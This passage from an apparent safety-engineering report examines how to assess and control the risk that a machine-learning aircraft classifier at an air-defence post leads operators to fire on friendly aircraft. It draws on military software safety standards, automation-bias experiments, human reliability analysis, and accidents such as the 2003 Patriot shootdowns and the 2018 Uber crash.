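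|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way for anyone or anything to detect a fault and step in safely | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent a mishap | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 |
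| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety-significant information | 5 |

Index 4, which applies to less severe outcomes, requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires that testing to be in-depth and adds an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. If the developer leaves out any of this work, the programme manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal acceptance of the extra risk. The standard rates that risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4.

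### Where the airfield's classifier belongs

A developer could make a good case for category 4. The classifier supplies information, the operator decides, and no missile launches if the operator does nothing. Under the standard's wording, the operator does not have to act to avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft. The index would then be 3, and nobody would have to analyse the design or the code.

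This case depends on the operator judging each aircraft independently. If the operator tends to confirm whatever label the classifier assigns, the classifier in effect makes the decision. The standard bases the category on the system's design, which includes an operator, and has no step for measuring how often this happens.

Category 3 is easier to defend, because information that helps decide whether to shoot at an aircraft is surely safety-critical. But category 3 requires several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. When there is one aircraft, the operator can use the flight schedule and the radio. Jamming makes the radio unusable, and when there are four aircraft at once, the operator has time to check only the radar picture, which is not independent of the classifier.

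| What the operator does | Category | Index | Analysis required besides in-depth testing | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently and treats the label as one piece of information | 4 | 3 | Requirements and architecture | Medium |
| Relies on the label but has time for several independent checks | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | Serious |
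| Relies on the label and has time only for the radar picture | 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
| Confirms every hostile label | 1, in effect | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High |

The same classifier can therefore move from the first row to the third during a busy night. Its developer has to choose one category in advance, and the sensible choice is the one for the worst night that can reasonably be expected at the post.

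The opposite error, missing a hostile aircraft, complicates matters further. When a hostile aircraft approaches, the operator has to act quickly to prevent an attack, which resembles the description of displayed information in category 2. A safety engineer might reply that an enemy attack is not a mishap, because the enemy intends it, and that missing the aircraft is a failure of performance. That may be correct under the standard, but then the process ignores this error, which nobody reviews, when deciding how rigorously to check the software.

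### The Navy's adaptations

Moving the classifier to index 1 would not solve the problem, because the extra analysis suits ordinary software better than learned systems. Reading the classifier's code could reveal a conventional mistake, such as a height in feet where the formula uses metres, but not which aircraft the classifier gets wrong, since that depends on millions of parameters.

Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, research funded by the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy's weapon safety office. They argue that completing all the index 1 work on a learned function would probably be impossible, so they propose reducing how much depends on the function. For information that could lead to a catastrophe, they regard category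 3 as the safest available, which would rule out category 4 for the airfield's classifier.

In the paper's invented example, two robots deliver hazardous packages. Each robot navigates by satellite until it nears the recipient, and then an image-recognition network takes over. Handing a package to the wrong person would be catastrophic. If the network alone recognises the recipient, nothing can catch its mistake. An independent check on the recipient's identity would reduce the network's control and could justify a better category.

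This is good engineering when the added check works. But the cheapest check to add is often a person, and if that person just accepts the network's answer, the category is lower but the delivery is no safer. Developers also have an incentive to assume the person will be effective, because a lower category requires less analysis. Anyone who lowers a category by adding an operator should have to show how often that operator catches errors.

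Navy engineers also needed a way to recognise which functions require special treatment. In *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) propose counting a function as AI if its developers built it from approximate data, such as simulations, or from a sample of a larger population. This definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is and focuses on the data used to build the function, which is the reason its test results may not carry over to real use.

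A year later, Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, set out 14 tasks for checking learned functions, spread over five stages from requirements to testing. Several of them would help at the airfield:

- Developers have to justify using a learned function at all instead of conventional code, and justify the amount of autonomy it has.
- They set aside randomly selected test data before any developer uses it, which prevents the classifier from learning the answers to its own test.
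- They state how often each important feature appears in the training data, and how well the function should perform when features are missing. For the classifier, this would include its expected error rate when jamming blocks the identification reply.
- They count each kind of right and wrong answer separately, so that a low rate of false hostile labels cannot conceal a high rate of missed hostile aircraft.

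A project gets one of five levels of confidence, from "minimally confident" to "highly confident", depending on which tasks it completes and at which stages. The lowest level requires only the first four tasks, which consist mainly of written justifications and discussions. "Highly confident" requires more checking than "confident", but none of the levels corresponds to an error rate, so a planner cannot convert them into terms like "occasional" or "seldom".

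The tasks also provide little information about whether a particular mission resembles the training data. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by pairing the tasks with a structured safety argument that commanders can re-examine before each use. Commanders would ask whether the environment lies within the range of the training data and, if not, how it differs and whether collecting more data could justify using the system there. In the helicopter exercise, asking those questions would have exposed the problem before the first flight arrived.

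### The Army and the Air Force

The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which must certify equipment as safe before soldiers receive it, has begun a similar adaptation. Mutuel (2024) reported in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* that the current requirements were probably unsuited to AI. The office had started to revise its software safety rules, AMCOM Regulation 385-17, including the criteria for how much control a piece of software has and how much rigour it needs.

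It was also adding STPA, the method of looking for unsafe actions, to its existing analyses. STPA examines what an operator does in a particular situation, so it could correct part of the weakness in the categories. Mutuel describes such methods as a way forward but not a complete solution. The office also wants to assess the risk from the equipment together with the risk from how soldiers use it. That would suit the airfield, where the classifier's category depends on how many aircraft the operator must handle.

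The Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an airworthiness advisory, is more cautious. It warns that learned functions typically do not meet all of the Air Force's expectations for verifying software. Programme offices may need special architectures and tailored criteria, and the advisory recommends consulting the service's specialists early.

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) already allows a programme to tailor its list of rigour tasks if both the buyer and the developer approve. A programme could therefore adopt the Navy's 14 tasks. It could also adopt a much weaker list, and a buyer who knows little about machine learning might not notice that it was weaker.

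### The unfinished revision

A revised standard could settle much of this, but progress has been slow. The Air Force drafted MIL-STD-882F in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". Green (2023) wrote in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that the draft had defined some safety tasks for contractors, but its criticality matrix and index for AI were still under development.

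DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that by October 2024 a joint working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was still considering whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. The Pentagon had amended the standard in September 2023, but that amendment, Change 1, was meant to address civilian harm.

The new version does not appear to have come out. In June 2026 a commercial catalogue still listed the amended 2012 text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the most current. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, an engineering paper from September 2025, also treats 882E as the current standard. It uses ISO 26262, a civilian standard, for detail that 882E lacks on reducing risks.

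### Counting errors or checking the work

Counting errors produces a number that planners can use in the Army's matrix, and it requires no understanding of the software's internals. Its main weakness is that the number applies only to conditions like those in the test, and rare errors would take centuries to measure.

Checking the developer's work can find a fault, such as training data that contain no helicopters, before it causes any errors. It is also the only practical option where even one failure in a million would be too many. But the Navy's slides contain no evidence of how much the 14 tasks reduce error rates, and a developer could complete all of them and still produce a classifier that is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

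The standard's reason for avoiding probabilities is less persuasive for a classifier than for most software, because a classifier does the same small job thousands of times and people can count its mistakes. Nagy and colleagues compare a learned system to a person in training and say that expectations for both need to include a likelihood of success. A safety office probably could not hold a system to such an expectation without estimating its error rate.

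Researchers on civilian systems also favour combining several kinds of evidence. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) identifies extensions to conventional methods that might together partly close the gap with ordinary safety-critical systems. At the airfield, the rigour tasks can establish whether the test tracks were a fair sample and whether the developer kept them separate from the training data, and the count can then put a limit on the error rate. If the post could use only one of these approaches, it should choose the count, because an error rate near 1 per cent would show up within weeks.

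The planners should record that the system put no wrong hostile labels on 300 friendly tracks, and that those tracks came from two weeks of peacetime traffic, were labelled by one version of the software and included only 15 helicopters. The upper limit on the rate of wrong labels is 1 per cent overall and 18 per cent for helicopters. The operator would have to catch more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels to bring the overall limit on harmful events below the "frequent" anchor of one in 500, and more than 90 per cent to bring it below one in 1,000.

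## Estimating how often the person will catch the error

After two weeks of perfect results, the airfield's planners still cannot rule out 6 wrong hostile labels a month. People usually offer the reassurance that an operator checks every hostile label. If the operator misses one wrong label in ten, 6 wrong labels a month lead to an average of 0.6 wrong engagements, and a friendly track with a 1 in 100 chance of being labelled hostile has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being engaged.

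That multiplication is correct only if the operator is no more likely to make a mistake when the classifier has made one. Experiments and accident inquiries give reasons to doubt that this condition holds.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong output, as when the operator confirms a wrong hostile label, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Under the airfield's procedure, any hostile aircraft labelled friendly leads to an error of omission.

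People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the USS *Vincennes* as an example. In their account, the Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. Jatho and Kroll's account, in which a tracking number was reassigned, suggests confusion more than distrust. The two are often hard to tell apart afterwards.

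### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to the airfield operator's job. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they answered and then received advice said to come from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could keep or change their answer.

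The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an earlier run of the same experiment that Horowitz and Kahn conducted with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published in 2024. They found that automation bias does not simply fall as people learn about AI. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and those with more knowledge judged it better.

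When the AI's advice was wrong, 8.3 per cent of the cadets' answers changed to match it, against 18.2 per cent of the public's. These figures come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture, and they allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The 95 per cent interval for the cadets runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. (The paper's lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.)

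Even the 8.3 per cent probably understates the problem. People whose first answer was wrong had no reason to change it when wrong advice agreed with them, so they were not counted as biased. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, they changed about 11 per cent of their right answers after wrong advice. The public got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, little better than chance, and the same calculation gives 35 per cent for them.

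The results for algorithm aversion are harder to use. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 trials, but only about half of the 516 came with correct advice, so the count seems to include many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. It is sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more, but this means that a good test record can make operators less likely to question a label. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when the automation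 was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The airfield's planners therefore cannot assume that the operator will stay just as alert when the classifier improves.

The comparison between the cadets and the public has weaknesses. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and nobody's life depended on the answers. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. The most important difference from the airfield is that the cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the operator sees the label first.

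### Effort, expertise and combined performance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they already had a favourable view of AI. At the airfield, confirming a label takes one action, while finding a good reason to reject it can take the full 105 seconds of checks.

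The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers more hopeful evidence. Nine of the studies it reviews found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did a task from their own work. The survey suggests that much of the automation bias in earlier studies arose because participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. This is plausible, and a good reason not to apply the public's 18.2 per cent to a trained operator. But incentives cannot fully explain the bias, since the people in the Patriot and Uber accidents below were doing their own jobs and had strong reasons to be right.

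In a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. This sometimes happens because people cannot tell when the machine is wrong, so they overrule it when it is right.

Suppose the airfield's operator catches 90 per cent of wrong hostile labels but also rejects 10 per cent of correct ones. In a month with 6 wrong labels and 20 correct ones, the post would on average wrongly engage 0.6 friendly aircraft and let 2 hostile ones through. That makes 2.6 errors, compared with 6 if the post acted on every hostile label. If the operator became suspicious and rejected 40 per cent of correct labels, 8 hostile aircraft would get through and the total would be 8.6. The operator and classifier together would then make more errors than the classifier alone, but would still shoot down fewer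 friendly aircraft. Planners need separate rates for the two errors because an average score for the team does not distinguish between them.

In some jobs the person should not intervene at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a correction makes a crash more likely. Nobody has shown that the airfield's classifier deserves that much trust.

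### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

At 02.48 local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, ZG710, killing both crew members. This account follows the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

The Tornado was returning from a mission and had just begun its descent towards its base. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent a coded request for identification and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

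Patriot follows written rules, so this case is evidence about the people supervising a machine, not about how learned systems fail. The inquiry could identify the faulty rule. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria.

The battery crew's check failed for several reasons. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show. The missing reply therefore counted against the Tornado twice, first as one of the computer's criteria and then as apparent confirmation for the crew. A second, unencrypted identification code might have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its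 headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

Training also made the crew less likely to catch the error. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

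These people were awake, at their post and following the rules. They failed as a safeguard because almost everything they could check came from the same machine or depended on the same missing signal. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that an inadequately trained crew makes a system fully automated in practice, whatever its official mode. Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and warned in 1992 about using its automatic mode.

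After the Tornado incident, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone would have to take a second look before the system could fire. This check failed on 2 April, when Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a different account, from a 2019 CNA report, in which an operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny".

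The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged that Patriot had successfully engaged eight of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and the board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Although the error rate per observation was extremely low, two of the 11 engagements were wrong.

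### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

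| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, holds back the brakes for one second and gives no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
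| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car's software relied partly on machine learning, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Design choices written into the software made that mistake fatal. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her past positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

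The operator was streaming a television programme and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

Her distraction was extreme, but a drop in attention was foreseeable. The test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and research reviewed by the NTSB, in settings from air traffic control to ships, shows that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures when it rarely fails. The company had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom watched the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, according to Fortune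 (2019).

Uber's engineers had weakened other safeguards because they counted on the operator. The software delayed emergency braking for a second, partly to give her time to take over, and it would not brake hard only to make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, to avoid possible radar interference. In the last second, the system depended on the operator taking over, but she had been relying on the software. A safety analysis that counted the operator and the software as separate layers would therefore have overstated the car's protection.

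The crew's error in the Tornado case was one of commission, and the Uber operator's was mainly one of omission. More attention would probably have saved the pedestrian in Tempe. It would have helped less in the Tornado case, because the crew were already paying attention but lacked other information.

### A person who stopped an automated error

People sometimes catch such errors, even under great pressure. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

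Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and not fully trustworthy, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Two of these reasons came from outside the system that had made the error. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado had nothing equivalent. A headquarters that knew where the Tornado was could have provided a check, as ground radar did for Petrov, but the battery had only a weak link to it.

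Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that people running automated early-warning systems could defer to the machine in a crisis instead of using their own judgement. Petrov's correct dismissal of a false missile warning in 1983 shows that this is not inevitable. But one success cannot show how often people succeed, and Petrov later admitted he had been unsure. If the attack had been real, his distrust of the warning would have been a disastrous case of algorithm aversion.

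### Dependence in human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers have used human reliability analysis for decades to estimate how often people will fail at the steps of a task. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes how to do this as part of a plant's wider risk assessment. In the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an analyst draws the task as a branching tree, gives each step a probability of error, and combines the probabilities.

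If two steps are dependent, THERP raises the probability of failure at the second step before multiplying the two probabilities. N is the chance that a person fails at the second step when the first has no influence on it. If the first step has failed, the chance of failing at the second rises above N by an amount that depends on how closely the two are connected.

| Dependence | Chance of the second failure | Weight on certain failure |
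|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1/20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 1/7 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 1/2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five equations are versions of one formula, a + (1 − a)N, where a is the weight in the last column. On one reading, the second step fails automatically a fraction a of the time and otherwise fails at its ordinary rate, N. At high dependence a is one half, so half of the second checks would add no protection.

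The formulas are less exact than they look. Yang and Park point out that the THERP handbook gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used the weights unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to revise the weights, using errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated weights between 20 and 100 per cent, all above THERP's value for moderate dependence. These estimates are preliminary, because each rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. They are also probably too high, because the calculation assumes that an action free of dependence fails once in 1,000 attempts, whereas the students failed the first action in these pairs between 6 and 33 per cent of the time. The calculation therefore counts ordinary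 student mistakes as dependence. A more useful finding for the airfield is that dependence tended to be higher when both actions used the same area of the display.

Applying these formulas to a classifier and its operator extends the method. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, explains that existing models of dependence connect two consecutive human failures. Nobody designed or tested them for a machine's failure followed by a person's. The NRC's newer model examines how a first failure changes the context for later actions. That idea carries over more naturally, since a wrong "hostile" label changes what the operator expects to see. The THERP levels are still useful for testing how much the result depends on assuming independence.

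### The airfield's combined error rate

The planners assume that an operator who saw no label would mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one 10 per cent of the time, so N is 0.1. This figure is invented. The cadets' 8.3 per cent is close to it but does not measure N, because it includes the influence of wrong advice.

The next table combines N with the 1 per cent limit on the classifier's error rate, which allows 6 wrong labels a month. The last column shows the same calculation for a much better operator, whose N is 0.01.

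| Dependence | Chance that the operator confirms a wrong label | Wrong engagements a month | Rate per friendly track | Wrong engagements a month if N is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 0.6 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.9 | 1 in 690 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 23% | 1.4 | 1 in 440 | 0.9 |
| High | 55% | 3.3 | 1 in 180 | 3.0 |
| Complete | 100% | 6 | 1 in 100 | 6 |

These figures are the maximum number of wrong engagements that the test result allows under each assumption, not forecasts. A classifier with an error rate well below the 1 per cent limit would cause far fewer.

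With an independent check, the rate just reaches the Army's "likely" anchor of 1 in 1,000. At moderate dependence it is already higher than the "frequent" anchor of 1 in 500. A fatal event is extremely high risk at both levels, so the commander would see the same rating throughout the table, even though the number of wrong engagements varies tenfold.

The last column shows why the source of the dependence matters. If the check is independent, cutting the operator's mistakes to a tenth also cuts wrong engagements to a tenth. At high dependence, the same improvement cuts them only from 3.3 to 3.0. Training operators to recognise aircraft better would then achieve very little, unless it also changed how they use the label.

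Dependence can arise even if the label does not influence the operator. Suppose 90 per cent of friendly flights are easy to identify and the operator gets 5 per cent of them wrong. The other 10 per cent are hard, perhaps because a damaged aircraft is off course and cannot reply to the identification signal, and the operator gets 55 per cent of these wrong. The operator's average error rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55, or 10 per cent, as the planners assumed. But if the classifier's wrong labels all fall on the hard flights, the operator will confirm 55 per cent of them, the same as at high dependence. Hiding the label would not reduce this rate, and the operator would need information that makes those flights easier to identify.

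THERP analysts choose a level of dependence by considering how closely the two steps are related in function, place and time. At the airfield, the label and the radar picture come from the same radar, and the operator checks one within seconds of seeing the other. With one aircraft, the operator also has time for the other two checks, so low dependence is a reasonable guess. High dependence is more realistic with four aircraft at once, because the operator doesn't have time for those checks.

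If four of the month's six wrong labels appear on quiet nights and two during a rush, wrong engagements come to 4 × 0.145 + 2 × 0.55, or about 1.7. Nearly two-thirds of them would happen during the rush, although only a third of the wrong labels do. An average dependence level for the whole month would not show this difference.

### Measuring the operator's catch rate

The post can measure how often operators confirm a wrong label instead of relying on THERP's weights. In an exercise with the launchers disconnected, staff could replay recorded friendly tracks with hostile labels and count the confirmations. If operators confirmed 7 of 20 wrong labels, the estimated chance of confirming one would be 35 per cent, which is between THERP's values for moderate and high dependence. At the classifier's limit, that would mean about 2 wrong engagements a month.

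Such a test needs far fewer trials than testing the classifier, because the error rate to be ruled out is much larger. By the same calculation as for the classifier, 14 catches in a row rule out a miss rate of 20 per cent or more, which is enough to bring the limit on wrong engagements below 1 in 500. Ruling out 10 per cent takes 29 in a row. But 29 catches by one alert operator would be weak evidence about the rest of the shift.

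The conditions of the exercise matter more than the number of trials. Staff should use tracks that the classifier itself got wrong, or the most similar ones they can find, because a random sample would include too few flights that are hard to classify. Some of these tracks should appear four at a time. Operators who know that an exercise contains wrong labels will look for them, so staff should scatter a few among many correct ones over several weeks. Even then, an exercise can only partly reproduce real duty, which General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

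## Choosing controls

In step three, planners look for controls to lower the risks they have assessed. The airfield's test results are consistent with up to 6 wrong hostile labels a month. If the operator's mistakes depend heavily on the classifier's, up to 3.3 of those labels end with the post firing at a friendly aircraft. The post's main control so far is the operator's approval, so the planners have to decide what to add to it.

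### The manual's order of preference

The U.S. Army manual divides controls into three kinds. Educational controls make people aware of a hazard and train them to deal with it. Physical controls include barriers, guards and warning signs. Hazard elimination controls prevent or reduce exposure, and the manual ranks three ways of doing this. Engineering comes first because it deals with the hazard at its source. Administrative measures, such as relief workers, breaks and rotation, come second. Protective equipment comes last because the hazard remains, and nothing else protects the wearer if the equipment fails.

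The manual does not discuss learned systems, so the placements in this table are judgements.

| Control | Place in the order | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the operating envelope | Engineering if equipment enforces the limit, administrative if people do | How many aircraft a wrong label can endanger |
| Independent sensor or rule that can block a launch | Engineering | Whether a wrong approval leads to a launch |
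| Classifier declines to answer when unsure | Engineering | How many wrong labels reach the operator |
| Operator judges before seeing the label | Administrative | How far the label influences the operator |
| Planted test cases | Administrative | How alert the operator stays |
| Training on the classifier's known errors | Educational | Which labels the operator doubts |
| Practised way to work without the classifier | Administrative | Whether the post can afford to switch it off |
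| A person must approve | Administrative | Whether a wrong label leads to a launch |
| Order to the missile to self-destruct | Closest to protective equipment | Whether a wrong launch kills anyone |

### Human approval as a control

The manual does not specify which type of control human approval is, though it lists "oversight personnel" as a physical control, alongside barriers and signs. Unlike a barrier, however, approval only works if someone is paying attention, which depends on the staffing, rest and time that administrative measures provide. If approval is an administrative control, it should not be the only control. According to the manual, units normally use administrative controls together with others that prevent exposure more directly.

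Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point to members of Congress in September 2026: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The person who makes the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that policymakers should also ask what happens when a system fails in a particular environment. For a planner, this means identifying what would stop a wrong label if the operator did not.

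Approval is still worth having because, even at high dependence, the airfield's operator stops 2.7 of the 6 wrong labels. Without that check, the post could fire at nearly twice as many friendly aircraft. But engineers may weaken other safeguards because a person is there, as Uber's did when they delayed the test car's emergency braking.

### Controls built into the equipment

A limit on the operating envelope restricts where, when or against what the post may use the classifier. If a two-week test included only 15 helicopters, for example, the post could refuse to act on hostile labels for anything flying as slowly as a helicopter. This is the easiest control to evaluate in advance, because planners can count the flights it excludes. It is also quick to apply, as Waymo's same-day weather restrictions showed.

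With this limit, a slow hostile aircraft gets through unless the post has another way to identify it. The limit fails if nobody can tell when the system has crossed it. Speed works as a limit because the radar measures it directly, whereas someone has to decide what counts as "unusual traffic." People can overlook a written order on a busy night, so it is better for the launcher to enforce the limit.

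An independent sensor or rule can block a launch that the operator has already approved. For example, a rule might stop the launcher from firing at any aircraft that matches the time and route of a scheduled friendly flight. If the rule blocked 90 per cent of wrong approvals, the limit would fall from 3.3 wrong engagements a month to 0.33. But the aircraft that the classifier misidentifies are probably late or off course, so the rule would miss them too. If it blocked only 40 per cent of wrong approvals, the limit would be 2.0.

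Such a rule should be able to stop a launch but never order one, so that its errors cannot kill a friendly crew. Its errors can still let in an enemy who imitates a scheduled flight. Checks can also easily lose their independence, as happened when the Tornado's missing identification reply misled both the Patriot computer and its crew. Petrov's case suggests that a separate sensor can help. The post would have to measure how much by replaying its hardest recorded flights and counting how many the rule would have protected.

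The developer could also let the classifier output "unknown" by replacing its single threshold with two. It would output "hostile" above the upper threshold, "friendly" below the lower one and "unknown" in between. This could bring some doubtful "friendly" labels to the operator's attention, which nothing else at the post does.

The post's rule for aircraft labelled unknown matters more than the thresholds. Suppose the classifier labels 30 friendly aircraft a month as unknown, including 4 of the 6 it would have wrongly called hostile. If the post never fires at an unknown aircraft, only 2 wrong labels remain, and at high dependence they lead to 1.1 wrong engagements. If the operator may decide alone, and mistakes 10 per cent of friendly aircraft for hostile ones, the 30 unknowns add another 3 wrong engagements, for a total of 4.1 compared with the original 3.3. Holding fire is therefore safer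 for friendly crews, but it means the post doesn't engage hostile aircraft labelled unknown.

This control fails when the classifier is wrong but its score is high, which ARI warns can happen outside the training conditions. Tesla's visibility check is a discouraging precedent. Before relying on "unknown", the post should check recorded flights to see how many wrong labels had scores between the two thresholds.

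### Controls on how the operator works

The post could reduce the label's influence by having operators record their own judgement before the display shows the label. Hiding the label is not enough under the present procedure, because operators review only aircraft labelled hostile, so an operator asked to judge an aircraft would already know the classifier's decision.

The operator would have to judge friendly-labelled aircraft too, so someone would be reviewing the friendly labels for the first time. With 620 tracks a month and up to 105 seconds for each, this would take up to about 18 hours a month. The operator would have time for it on quiet nights, but not when several aircraft arrive together. The post would also need a rule that it fires only if both the operator and the classifier judge the aircraft hostile. Otherwise, the operator's mistakes would add to the classifier's.

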